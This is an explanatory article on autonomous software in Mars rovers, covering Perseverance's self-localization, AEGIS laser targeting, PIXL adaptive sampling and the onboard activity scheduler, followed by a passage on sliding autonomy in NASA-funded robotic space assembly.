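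Perseverance's planners had evidence from previous drives on the same stretch, where the wheels had shown little tendency to sink, though the rover could still have hit a patch of soft sand. Spirit's team had no comparable test of the crust at Troy before that rover's wheels broke it.

Failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive. Because the rover kept going past 20 metres, at least one measurement must have succeeded by then. The ground then became more varied and visual odometry worked normally again.

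### The update of August 2025

The AutoNav Roundtable also proposed changes to the driving software. The 14 changes, 12 to ENav and two to a new system for finding the rover's position, reached Perseverance in August 2025, 16 months after the group began work. Raising the tilt limit from 20 to 24 degrees had taken only two sols, because operators just had to change a stored setting and the simulations were ready.

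Engineers normally repeat a set of driving tests on a full-scale copy of Perseverance before they send the rover new software. But they had removed some of the copy's wheel motors for endurance tests, which showed that Perseverance should be able to drive 100 kilometres in total. When the copy returned in March 2025, its middle wheels had no motors and rolled freely. The project postponed its final software review by six weeks, but the driving team still could not finish its tests.

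The project decided to install the software on schedule anyway. Engineers first tested the changes that they could not switch off. They used settings to keep the other new features off until each had passed its tests. This testing took months, and some features were still off when Maimone and colleagues wrote their account, partly because the team was short of staff.

This kept untested features from affecting a drive, as long as the switches worked and the new code did nothing while switched off. But it also meant installing the update brought only some of its benefits. Maimone and colleagues call the arrangement unusual but reasonable.

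### Finding the rover on a map

By this time, uncertainty about the rover's position often limited how far it could drive. Small errors in visual odometry add up, and on long drives the estimated position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The software therefore enlarges the keep-out zones as this uncertainty grows.

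Suppose two keep-out zones leave a corridor 20 metres wide. If the rover's position is uncertain by 8.4 metres, the software expands each zone by that much, which leaves only 3.2 metres for a rover 2.7 metres wide. With an uncertainty of 1.5 metres, the corridor would be 17 metres wide. As the uncertainty grows, the corridor eventually closes on the map, and the drive ends even though the real ground is clear.

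People used to correct the position after each drive by comparing the rover's pictures with a map made from orbit, which took a command cycle. The furthest Perseverance had driven without this help was 699.9 metres over three sols. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, describe how the rover can now do the comparison itself, using a method called global localization:

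1. The rover stops and uses the Sun to check which way it is facing.
2. It takes five pairs of pictures that together show the ground all around it.
3. The software converts them into an overhead picture and a height map.
4. It compares these with the orbital map at every position within about 30 metres of the estimated one.
5. The best match gives the corrected position.

In a trial on pictures from 264 earlier stops, the typical error was 0.36 metres, and 99 per cent of the results were within 0.93 metres of the positions people had found.

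The rover's main computers are too slow for this work, so Perseverance does it on a smartphone processor that it had used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This chip is much faster but has no special protection against radiation, which can change the data in its memory. Nash's team therefore had the chip do the calculation at least twice, clearing the memory in between, and send the answers to a main computer for comparison.

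At first, the rover accepted answers only if they were identical. In a January 2025 test, two runs gave positions 1 millimetre apart, so the rover rejected both. Engineers found faulty memory cells, of which Maimone and colleagues counted at least 46, and kept the program from using them, but new faults kept appearing. The team then changed the rule to accept answers whose positions and uncertainties agreed within 10 centimetres. Requiring an exact match had been too strict because each pixel on the orbital map covers 25 centimetres of ground.

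On 2 February 2026, after the rover had driven itself 159 metres, the first run failed because one of the pictures had been corrupted on its way to the processor. The next two runs gave identical answers, and the rover moved its estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut its uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres. Two weeks later, after a drive that people had planned, the first two runs agreed and the rover corrected its estimated position by 35 centimetres.

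JPL says Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. Two successful corrections are too few to establish that, and the rover would still need enough energy, a route to follow and an orbital map that covers the route.

Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory errors, because two runs are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. It would not catch a mistake in the map, or a case where two patches of ground look so alike that the software picks the wrong one every time. The trial on earlier pictures gives some reassurance about such mistakes, and further checks reject weak matches and very large corrections. These checks matter because a false match would give the rover the wrong position and also reduce its uncertainty about that position. The software would then draw tighter keep-out zones in the wrong places. ENav could still avoid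 rocks it detected, but it might drive the rover into soft sand that people had marked on the map.

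## Letting a rover choose what to measure

Instruments that need careful aim, such as ChemCam on Curiosity, are the hardest to use in the hours between the end of a drive and the next plan from Earth. ChemCam fires a laser at a spot less than a millimetre across, turning a little of the rock into glowing gas, and uses the light to identify the chemical elements in the rock.

Curiosity's team used to fill some of this time with blind targeting, in which ChemCam fired at a preset angle and hit whatever was there. Since May 2016, the rover has also been able to use AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), JPL software that finds the kind of rock scientists have requested and aims the laser at it. Starting in 2010, Opportunity used an earlier version to aim a camera. Perseverance has used AEGIS since May 2022 with SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam. A bad choice wastes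 a few minutes of laser time, much less than the sol lost by waiting.

### From a picture to a laser shot

Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, describe how the software works on Curiosity:

1. After a drive, the rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras, in a direction that people chose beforehand.
2. A program called Rockster finds sharp changes in brightness, joins nearby edges and keeps those that form closed outlines. On Mars, a closed outline is usually a rock.
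3. AEGIS measures each outlined object's brightness, size, shape and distance.
4. It discards objects that are unsafe or unsuitable, such as rocks that are too small or more than 7 metres away, the laser's usual range.
5. It ranks the rest using a profile that scientists have set.
6. The mast turns towards the highest-ranked target, and the laser fires at a small grid of points on it.

Scientists can change the profile, the number of targets and the type of measurement for each run. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that the process up to the first laser shot usually takes four to eight minutes.

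Rockster works from brightness alone, so it sometimes makes mistakes, such as including a rock's shadow in the outline. Engineers usually set it to miss some real rocks rather than outline things that are not rocks, because a false target wastes an observation.

The safety checks in step 4 matter because the laser could damage the rover, and pointing the telescope too near the Sun could damage the instrument. AEGIS uses the current positions of the arm and suspension to rule out any target that would put them in the beam. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Perseverance's ordinary flight software then checks every command again and refuses unsafe ones. A refusal would protect the rover but lose the observation. As of May 2026, AEGIS had never triggered one on Perseverance. If the rover or its arm moves after AEGIS has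 chosen a target, the software cancels the observation because the earlier check no longer applies.

### Three rocks and two profiles

AEGIS gives each rock a score:

$$f = \beta_1\alpha_1x_1 + \beta_2\alpha_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_n\alpha_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is a measured feature, such as brightness. Scientists set $\alpha$ to 1 if they prefer high values of that feature and to −1 if they prefer low ones. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature counts.

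Suppose the rover finds three rocks within range. One team of scientists wants pale bedrock and another wants large, dark boulders. Both teams give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5, and both prefer larger rocks. The values are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Rock | Brightness | Size | Score for pale bedrock | Score for dark boulders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.25 = **1.15** | −0.9 + 0.25 = −0.65 |
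| Dark boulder | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 | −0.2 + 0.45 = **0.25** |
| Small pale rock | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.80 | −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.60 |

The rover would fire its laser at the slab for the first team and at the boulder for the second. The small rock ranks second for both teams, so the rover would measure it only if the team had allowed two targets.

JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) describes a run on Curiosity's sol 1400. Scientists had set the profile to prefer bright bedrock because the darker rocks in that area tended to lie loose on the surface. The rover drove 13 metres, took a picture and chose a pale patch of bedrock. ChemCam had fired at nine points on the patch less than 30 minutes after the picture was taken.

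The patch's chemistry suggested that it belonged to a sandstone layer called Stimson. AEGIS could not recognise the layer because it used only the rock's appearance. Scientists who want AEGIS to target a particular layer have to describe it by visible features that usually occur with it.

### Correcting the aim at a vein

AEGIS has a second mode for targets that people have already picked. Some of the most informative features on Curiosity's route are mineral veins, often less than 5 millimetres wide. JPL puts the typical uncertainty in the mast's aim at about 2 milliradians, or 2 millimetres per metre of distance. At 3 metres, the laser could land 6 millimetres away and miss the vein.

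In this mode, ChemCam first takes a close-up with its telescopic camera. AEGIS finds the vein in the picture and moves the aim to its centre, which adds 90 to 100 seconds. Without this correction, ChemCam could miss the vein. The team would then need another command cycle to try again, or would lose the chance to measure it if the rover drove away.

People delegate much less in this mode. The camera's view is 20 milliradians wide, so at 3 metres AEGIS can choose a target only within a circle 6 centimetres across, which people have already selected. Francis and Estlin wrote in 2018 that the correction had improved the aim in every run.

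### How often it picks the right rock

Opportunity's early runs showed that AEGIS has most trouble with scenes that contain few rocks. *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, 2014) lists the first 16 runs. In ten, almost everything the software detected was rock. One run reached its time limit without finding anything. In the other five, the images showed mainly soil. AEGIS found no target in two of these, which was reasonable, but in the other three it picked wheel tracks, part of the rover's cabling and something near the horizon.

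Francis and colleagues published a study of Curiosity's first year with AEGIS in *Science Robotics* in 2017. The rover used the software 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, 52 of them to choose targets. Emspak (2017) explains in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* that the team wanted bedrock from the Murray formation, layers of mudstone that may have settled in ancient lakes. To learn whether the water's chemistry had changed over time, the scientists needed many similar measurements along the route.

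AEGIS selected the preferred material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent expected without it. The lower figure is an estimate, but the gap is far too large for chance to explain. Francis said in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that blind shots hit soil about half the time, which fits the estimate because many of the others presumably hit loose rocks instead of bedrock.

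Over roughly the first four years, AEGIS chose the preferred material more than 86 per cent of the time, according to JPL, while blind targeting would have done so less than 20 per cent of the time. These figures are a better guide to routine performance than the first year's because they cover a longer period and more terrain.

Perseverance's team can also change the profile for each run but has found that one profile works for long periods. This profile favours pale bedrock, because bedrock is usually lighter than the soil around it. Where there is no bedrock and the loose rocks are few, small or dark, AEGIS sometimes picks pale soil, and occasionally it picks nothing. One self-driven route ended on a slope with the navigation camera facing west, and the Sun shone into the picture. AEGIS found few objects and rejected them all because it could not measure their distances reliably. Francis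 and colleagues write that operators pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that series of drives.

### How much it adds

According to JPL, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance by 11 May 2026. That is about one target every six sols on Curiosity and every five on Perseverance since each team began using it routinely.

JPL also reports that ChemCam's average rose from 255 laser shots per sol to 311 after AEGIS came into use, an increase of 22 per cent. SuperCam typically fires about 300 shots at a target. If ChemCam fires a similar number, the increase amounts to one extra target every five or six sols, which is about how often AEGIS chose one. This suggests that most of AEGIS's targets did not replace ones that people would have picked, although other changes in the rover's work could have affected the average.

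AEGIS had a larger role in 2024, when Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. Over those 83 sols, SuperCam measured 112 rock and soil targets with its laser. AEGIS chose 56 of them and people chose the rest. The team used AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans, and in 12 plans it chose every target.

People planned most of the drives themselves during that period. Choosing a path and choosing laser targets were separate decisions, so the team could take back the choice of path while leaving many of the targets to software.

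### Longer measurements of rare minerals

Perseverance's X-ray instrument, PIXL, can decide how long to measure. As JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* explains, PIXL scans a patch of rock about the size of a postage stamp, one point at a time. It normally spends 10 seconds on each point, so a typical scan of 2,337 points takes at least six and a half hours. A mineral of interest may cover only a few of those points, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In one scan, grains of a chromium mineral covered nine of 2,346 points.

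*Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes how the instrument spends longer on such points. The software adds up the X-rays in several energy bands, most of which correspond to particular elements. It scales the totals so that only their pattern matters, then compares that pattern with a set of rules. If a rule matches, PIXL measures the point for another 30 seconds, which the team calls a long dwell. Engineers used machine learning to derive almost all the rules from PIXL's earlier measurements on Mars.

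People limit the number of long dwells, usually to 45 per scan. Those 45 dwells add 22.5 minutes. In that time, PIXL could have measured 135 more points, enlarging the scan by about 6 per cent.

The paper tests the rules on more than 13,300 points from sols 847 to 921. For each rule, scientists had set a minimum concentration it should detect.

| Rule | Points above the minimum that it detected | Points it selected that were below the minimum |
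|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 126 of 128 (98%) | 19 of 145 (13%) |
| Phosphorus | 54 of 58 (93%) | 22 of 76 (29%) |
| Titanium | 25 of 29 (86%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |
| Carbonates | 68 of 556 (12%) | 85 of 153 (56%) |

The paper gives false positive rates below 0.7 per cent for every rule, which look much better than the figures in the last column. The false positive rate is the share of all low-concentration points that a rule selected by mistake. Since nearly all points have low concentrations, this rate can be tiny even if more than half the points a rule selects are wrong. However, each mistake wastes only half a minute.

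The carbonate rule missed most of its targets because PIXL cannot detect carbon's X-rays directly. Its correct selections added little because these rocks contained so much carbonate that the ordinary measurements were already good enough. On one rock, carbonates took up 40 of the 60 long dwells. The paper suggests restricting or dropping the rule in such places. Only four of the copper rule's roughly 20 long dwells were on copper-rich points, and most of the others were on crystals that scattered X-rays in a way that resembled copper's signal.

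The longer measurements helped most with rare minerals. In one rock, they lowered the estimated phosphorus oxide content of its phosphate minerals from 10.4 to 7.9 per cent. In another, they showed that apparent traces of zinc and yttrium were false. They revealed no new trace elements, so their main benefit was preventing wrong conclusions.

### Missing the unexpected

Scientists can write a profile only for rocks they already think are worth finding. If the small pale rock in the example contained a mineral new to Mars, neither team's profile would rank it first. The 93 per cent success rate measures how often the software found what people had asked for, so it is not evidence against this objection.

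On Opportunity, AEGIS picked out wheel tracks, which Estlin and colleagues write could count as false positives because nobody had expected them in the image. But they also note that scientists had already made interesting discoveries in soil disturbed by the rovers' wheels. A profile can also give a skewed picture of an area, because the rover measures more pale bedrock than it would by chance. Although blind targeting wastes many shots on soil, it does not depend on anyone's idea of an interesting rock.

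The usual alternative to AEGIS is a blind shot or no laser measurement at all. Francis and Estlin wrote that without onboard autonomy, Curiosity would not have observed any of the roughly 130 targets AEGIS had chosen by March 2018. People can still choose different targets in the next plan. If a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has measured one, they can concentrate on the other two. NASA points out that early results can also help them notice something unusual before the rover moves on.

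Some of the targets AEGIS chose have had surprising compositions, including the rock with the most chlorine that ChemCam had ever measured and Perseverance's first find of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero Crater. AEGIS can find unexpected compositions because its profiles specify only how a rock should look, and the laser then measures what the rock is made of. No one knows how many discoveries the rover missed in the rocks that AEGIS ranked lower.

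The objection is stronger when a rover is covering ground quickly. In the 12 plans between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel for which AEGIS chose every target, the profile alone determined which rocks SuperCam's laser measured. PIXL largely avoids the problem, because it measures every point in a scan for at least 10 seconds and its rules can only add to that time.

A team could reduce the bias by changing the profile on some sols, or by occasionally measuring a low-ranked rock. It could also have software search for rocks unlike those the rover has already seen. AEGIS grew out of a larger research system called OASIS, which could prioritize pictures containing the most unusual rock. On Mars, such software would have to ignore shadows and stray cables, which can also look unusual.

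## Letting a rover rearrange its own day

AEGIS and PIXL make their choices within blocks of time that people have set aside. Since October 2023, Perseverance has also been able to move those blocks, using an onboard planner. The planner is the flight software in a larger system called Simple Planner, which also includes the tools people use on Earth. Rabideau and Benowitz point out that AI researchers would call the onboard planner a scheduler, because it picks times for activities that people have already listed, whereas Remote Agent worked out the activities from goals.

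### The cost of a fixed timetable

Perseverance used to work as Curiosity does, with a fixed start time and some spare time for every block of activity. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, report that Curiosity's blocks finished more than 20 per cent early on average, so a one-hour block would typically leave the rover waiting for 12 minutes or more.

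Waiting uses energy as well as time. Perseverance's nuclear power source produces less power than the rover uses while awake, so the battery recharges only during sleep. Planners also tended to assume colder conditions than the rover met, so heaters ran longer than necessary. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example from Curiosity's sol 1170, when a cautious estimate that the battery would run too low led planners to drop one activity and cut back weather measurements.

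Smaller margins would cause a different problem. If an activity overruns, the rover may have to cancel the next one and everything that depends on it, and people then have to work out where the plan stopped. Planners therefore set durations so that this happened in fewer than one plan in 100. Suppose a plan has 20 activities, each with an independent chance $p$ of overrunning. The team needs

$$1-(1-p)^{20} < 0.01$$

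which means that each activity can overrun only about once in 2,000 times. Every activity then needs a generous margin, although very few will use it on any given sol. Software on the rover can let activities share the spare time, because it can detect when each one ends.

### What people put in the plan

People send the rover a plan file that usually covers one to three sols. For each activity, the file gives:

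- how long it should take and how quickly it uses energy
- when it may start, and when the rover must cut it off
- any conditions, such as the success of an earlier drive
- which motors or instruments must be warm
- which other activities cannot run at the same time
- its place in the order of priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional.

The file also sets the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that should remain when the next plan starts. In the design that Rabideau and Benowitz described in 2017, only mandatory activities could use energy reserved for the next plan, and optional activities could never displace mandatory ones. The team had to ensure that all the mandatory activities would fit under ordinary conditions.

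### Building a schedule

The planner goes through the list once, starting with the highest priority:

1. It takes the next activity and finds the times when people allow it to start.
2. It rules out times that would break a limit, such as the total power the rover can use at once.
3. It works out the heating the activity needs and when the rover would have to be awake.
4. If everything fits, it adds the activity to the schedule and updates its forecast of the battery's charge.
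5. It moves on to the next activity, without going back to move or remove one it has already placed.

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part. A motor takes longer to warm up in the early morning than at midday, so moving a drive changes how long its heaters must run. To reduce computation, the planner treats the temperature as constant over intervals such as 15 minutes. It can also let two activities share one period of heating if they use the same equipment. During the sol, the software checks the actual temperatures and starts the heaters later if the equipment is warmer than forecast. Some heaters can run while the rover's computer is asleep.

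### Changing the schedule during the day

The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, about once an hour while it is awake, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. In the first year of use, each schedule took an average of 6 seconds to compute on a 133-megahertz processor that handles about 90 tasks.

The rover keeps working while the planner runs, so an activity might begin just as the planner is moving it. To prevent this, the planner does not change any activity due to start within a short period called the commit window.

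A separate program, the controller, runs about once a second and makes small adjustments without creating a new schedule. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If the activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller cancels the activity and the planner makes a new schedule.

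A full rescheduling can delay AutoNav's path-finding because both use the same processor. The controller handles minor changes, so the planner runs less often, and engineers could give it priority over path-finding without slowing drives much.

### One day on two timetables

Suppose a team wants Perseverance to do four things before a relay session at 15:00.

| Priority | Activity | Time allowed | May start | Condition |
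|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph a rock | 1 hour | 10:00–11:00 | None |
| 2 | Drive | 2 hours | 10:30–12:00 | Photographs finished, motors warm |
| 3 | Fire the laser at a rock in the new place | 1 hour | 11:00–14:00 | Drive succeeded |
| 4 | Film the sky (optional) | 30 minutes | 12:00–14:00 | Enough battery charge |

In this example, the rover's battery is at 78 per cent at 10:00 and must not fall below 40 per cent. Being awake uses 6 percentage points an hour, driving uses another 6, and sleeping adds 4. Perseverance's planners have used the 40 per cent minimum for drives, but the other numbers are invented, and the example ignores heater energy.

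If every activity takes all the time allowed, the battery will be at 72 per cent after the photographs, 48 after the drive and 42 after the laser shots. Filming would bring it down to 39, so planners using fixed times would leave the film out. The onboard planner leaves it out of the first schedule too, but can add it later.

On Mars, the photographs take only 30 minutes. Then a motor fault ends the drive after half an hour.

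| Fixed start times | Battery afterwards | Onboard planner | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:30 Takes photographs | 75% | 10:00–10:30 Takes photographs | 75% |
| 10:30–11:00 Waits | 72% | 10:30–10:45 Waits for motors to warm up | 73.5% |
| 11:00–11:30 Drives until the fault | 66% | 10:45–11:15 Drives until the fault | 67.5% |
| 11:30–14:00 Waits | 51% | 11:15–12:00 Sleeps | 70.5% |
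| 14:00–15:00 Sleeps | 55% | 12:00–12:30 Films the sky | 67.5% |
| | | 12:30–15:00 Sleeps | 77.5% |

The controller starts the drive 15 minutes early, as soon as the motors are warm. When the drive fails, the planner makes a new schedule without the laser shots, which required a successful drive. The rover now has enough energy for the film. By 15:00 it has made the film and has 22.5 points more charge than it would have had with fixed times. Most of the saving comes from the rover sleeping after the fault instead of staying awake for work it could no longer do.

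*Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes two failed attempts by Perseverance to collect a rock sample, on sols 942 and 947, soon after the planner entered service. Each time, the planner shut the rover down and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge. The team could therefore try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

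### What people still decide

People decide what each activity consists of, when it may run, whether it is optional and how low the battery charge may drop. The planner starts command sequences that people wrote, as the old timetable did, and it cannot move relay sessions. The checks that protect the rover from human command errors also apply to the planner's commands, and separate fault monitors track the battery.

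*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the project assured scientists the planner would change only the timing of their activities. If an observation has to happen at a particular time, for example because it depends on the position of the Sun, scientists can fix that time by giving the observation a very narrow window.

A fixed timetable had spare time before a drive, which protected it from earlier overruns. Without that gap, planners also have to guard against the risk that one slow activity will delay everything after it until the drive misses its last permitted start. They can prevent this by setting cutoff times for the earlier activities.

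Some equipment is poorly suited to flexible timing. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can disturb its force measurements. Planners therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even if sleeping between them could save energy.

SHERLOC, an instrument that searches for organic compounds, has a narrow permitted temperature range, and Waldram lists it among the equipment that tolerates flexible heating poorly. Gaines nevertheless credits the planner with improving its measurements. When start times were fixed, SHERLOC often became warmer than ideal while waiting to start. Now, if operators let its start time move, it can begin measuring soon after it is warm enough.

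### Why the planner is so simple

A planner that never revises a choice can miss a better schedule. Suppose activity A takes an hour and may start at 10:00 or 11:00, while activity B also takes an hour but must start at 10:00. If A has higher priority and the planner puts it at 10:00, B no longer fits. Moving A to 11:00 would let the rover do both. People can avoid the conflict by requiring A to start at 11:00, but they have to notice it first.

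Moffi and colleagues say that this is "not an optimal planner". The engineers wanted to remove the largest sources of waste and were willing to leave smaller ones. A thorough search would also have been hard to run on the rover's processor. Ten activities have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have more than two billion billion. Good search programs don't need to try them all, but their running time is hard to predict.

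The chosen method's calculation time is easier to predict. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) presents a formula in which this time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number of activities makes the calculation take at most about eight times as long. The engineers also proved that the calculation always finishes. They replaced a step that found the heating time by repeated approximation with a table lookup that always takes the same time.

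The team compared several designs and estimated how much testing each would need. One design would have predicted the length of each calculation and adjusted the commit window to match. They judged the gain too small to justify the extra code and testing, so the window has a fixed length. If a calculation finishes early, the controller can often recover the lost time by starting the next activity sooner.

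Simulations of two kinds of sol suggested that rescheduling promptly after unexpected events could recover 91 per cent of the greatest possible time saving in one kind and 93 per cent in the other. This supported the decision not to pursue small improvements in timing. But the study compared how often and how quickly the rover rescheduled, so it is weaker evidence about whether a more thorough search would help.

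A simple method also helps the people writing the plan, because they can at least be sure the planner will consider the most important activity first. But Gaines and colleagues found it hard to choose priorities, because the rover may have to reschedule in many situations.

### Features that stayed off

The engineers also wrote several features that the mission has never used on Mars. Waldram's examples include the following.

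| Feature | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Expanding activities | Continuing a drive for as long as time and energy allow |
| Switch groups | Choosing a longer or more demanding version of an activity if resources allow |
| Data limits | Taking the amount of data into account when choosing activities |
| Preferred times | Favouring a particular time within the permitted window |
| Complex conditions | Making an activity depend on a combination of earlier results |
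| Pausing for relay sessions | Interrupting an activity for a relay session and resuming it afterwards |

The reasons varied, but in each case the team judged that the benefit did not justify the work of testing the feature and fitting it into operations. The mission can also get some of the benefits in other ways. For instance, the team can lengthen a drive by letting it start early and continue until a set time of day, with the command sequence able to stop it if the battery runs low. This doesn't add another kind of decision for the planner to make.

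The planner missed one of the project's original aims, to help cut ground planning to five hours. By January 2025, ground planning still took 6.5 hours on average. Rabideau and Benowitz wrote that planning for Curiosity could often take more than nine hours, but better tools and more experienced staff could also explain much of the difference.

### How much the rover has used it

After tests and a staged introduction, the planner became Perseverance's normal way of working on 5 October 2023. The figures below come from Waldram and two talks by Chien, both titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025 and 2026).

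| Total since October 2023 | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | More than 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | More than 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | – |
| Activities requested by people | 7,810 | 11,864 | More than 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | More than 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

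The rover made about 16 schedules per sol in each of the first two periods. At 6 seconds each, they took just over a minute and a half of computing time per sol.

This is much stronger evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's two short runs. But most of the totals would have grown under the old timetable too. For example, the planner was in control on sol 1215, when Perseverance collected a sample from Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbes. People chose the rock, and they could have had the rover sample it at fixed times.

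### How much the planner has added

The clearest gain is in driving. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 extra metres in roughly its first year, about 6 per cent of the 13 kilometres the rover had driven by January 2025. The planner usually added tens of metres per drive, and as much as 75 metres on one drive. The rover takes about 48 minutes to cover 75 metres at its usual self-driving speed.

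Optional activities have let the team make more observations. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onwards, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the number of other activities. This percentage does not measure the gain in science, because a short film of the sky counts as much as a long measurement. Some of the optional activities might also have fitted into a fixed timetable anyway.

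The extra observations can also come at better times. Waldram describes the rover filming dust devils (small whirlwinds that lift dust) two hours earlier than planned, when they were easier to catch.

Chien thinks it matters more that the planner lets the team finish the whole sequence of work sooner. If the rover ends a sol with more energy, the team can avoid spending the next one recharging and start the main scientific task earlier. Before launch, mission planners estimated that the system would cut about 70 sols from Perseverance's main mission, which they expected to last about 1,000 sols (one and a half Martian years). But the planner entered service around sol 930, too late for most of that saving.

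A 2026 paper puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). In the same month, project members Chien, Francis and Gaines reported in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time had fallen "significantly".

A gain of that size is plausible, since the planner has added observations and driving distance and avoided some recharging. How much of it to credit to the planner depends on the baseline. A comparison with the sols before October 2023 would also reflect changes in the terrain, the scientific work and the team's experience. Simulating the same sols with fixed start times would avoid that problem, but the result would depend on the spare time allotted to each activity.

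### Energy saved and then lost

Perseverance cannot always use the energy that the planner saves, because the battery may fill up. In the four-activity example, suppose the rover gains another 30 points of charge overnight. With fixed times, it would start the next day at 85 per cent. With the planner, its charge would rise from 77.5 per cent to the maximum of 100, and the battery could not store the remaining 7.5 points, a third of the 22.5 that the planner saved.

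According to Waldram, the planner on the real rover also keeps the computer on when the battery is nearly full, to avoid overcharging. The rover used to send surplus energy through resistors, but staying awake drains the battery further. The planner can therefore save energy by letting the rover sleep, then use up some of that energy later by keeping it awake with nothing to do.

The team could use more of the energy by planning more work, but the power model on Earth is cautious. It often predicts that the battery will fall further than it does, so planners leave out activities the rover would have had enough energy for. This mismatch matters more now because the savings leave the rover with more energy that the model does not predict.

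Optional activities are a partial solution, because the team does not have to guarantee energy for them in advance. Their 96 per cent success rate suggests that the team could request more of them. The rover would probably have to skip more than 4 per cent if the forecasts were less cautious or the team requested more ambitious activities.

Waldram also suggests making the power models match the rover's behaviour more closely and letting the battery drain to a lower level. Draining it further would leave more room for recharging, but less reserve if something went wrong. The nuclear power source produces a little less each year, so the rover will gradually have less surplus energy and rely more on what the planner can save.

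## Passing control between operator and robot: assembly in space

Before sending each plan, Perseverance's team decides which choices the rover may make, and it can revise that decision only in the next command cycle. Sliding autonomy allows control of individual tasks to pass between an operator and a robot during the work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version for Trestle, a NASA-funded project in which robots assembled structures in a laboratory. They envisioned teams of robots building kilometre-wide solar power arrays in orbit, or habitats on Mars, while a few people on Earth supervised.

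The researchers thought full autonomy would fail too often, while steering every robot by hand would be slow and need many operators. They wanted the robots to do the routine work and a person to help with the rest.

### Building a square

*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes a team of three robots. The Crane was strong but imprecise, the Mobile Manipulator was a weaker but more precise arm on a wheeled base, and the Roving Eye carried a pair of cameras. The team built a square from four beams and four corner pieces, called nodes. The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so a node would roll away if a robot pushed a beam into it while nothing was holding it still.

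The robots built each side as follows:

1. The Crane lowers a hollow frame over a node to hold it in place.
2. The Roving Eye finds the node and the beam by the bar codes attached to them, and measures their positions.
3. The Mobile Manipulator, which holds the beam with an electromagnet, pushes one end into the node. The Roving Eye keeps measuring so that the arm can correct its aim.
4. The Crane and the Roving Eye move to the other end of the beam, and the robots dock that end too.
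5. The Mobile Manipulator lets go and moves to the next side to receive another beam.

Without help, the robots took 7.3 minutes per side on average and succeeded in 75 per cent of 24 attempts. If every side has the same independent chance of success, they would complete a whole square less than one time in three:

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

The control software, Syndicate, was designed with three layers. The behavioural layer ran the motors and sensors and reacted quickly to changes. The executive layer kept track of tasks and started them in the right order. A planning layer was supposed to choose the tasks, but the researchers had not yet built it, so the executive followed a fixed order. It could retry a failed task but, unlike Remote Agent, could not make a new plan.

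Each layer could also exchange information with the same layer on another robot. For example, the executives kept the Roving Eye from leaving for the next corner before the Mobile Manipulator had finished docking. During docking, the behavioural layers passed position measurements directly from the cameras to the arm.

### Dividing a task between person and machine

Syndicate split nearly every task into an action job and a monitoring job. Monitoring meant checking for failure and deciding when the task was complete. A person could do either job and leave the other to the software.

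| Task | Who acts | Who monitors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking a beam | Mobile Manipulator | Operator | The final clearance is about as small as the camera system's errors, but a person can look for other clues in the video |
| Finding a lost bar code | Operator, who points the camera | Software | A person can guess where to look, but cannot tell when the software has recognised the code |
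| Bracing a node | Operator, who moves the Crane | Roving Eye | The other robots need to know when the node is secure |

An operator searching for a bar code controlled only the camera's direction, while the software controlled the Roving Eye's wheels. When the search ended, control of the camera returned to its previous form.

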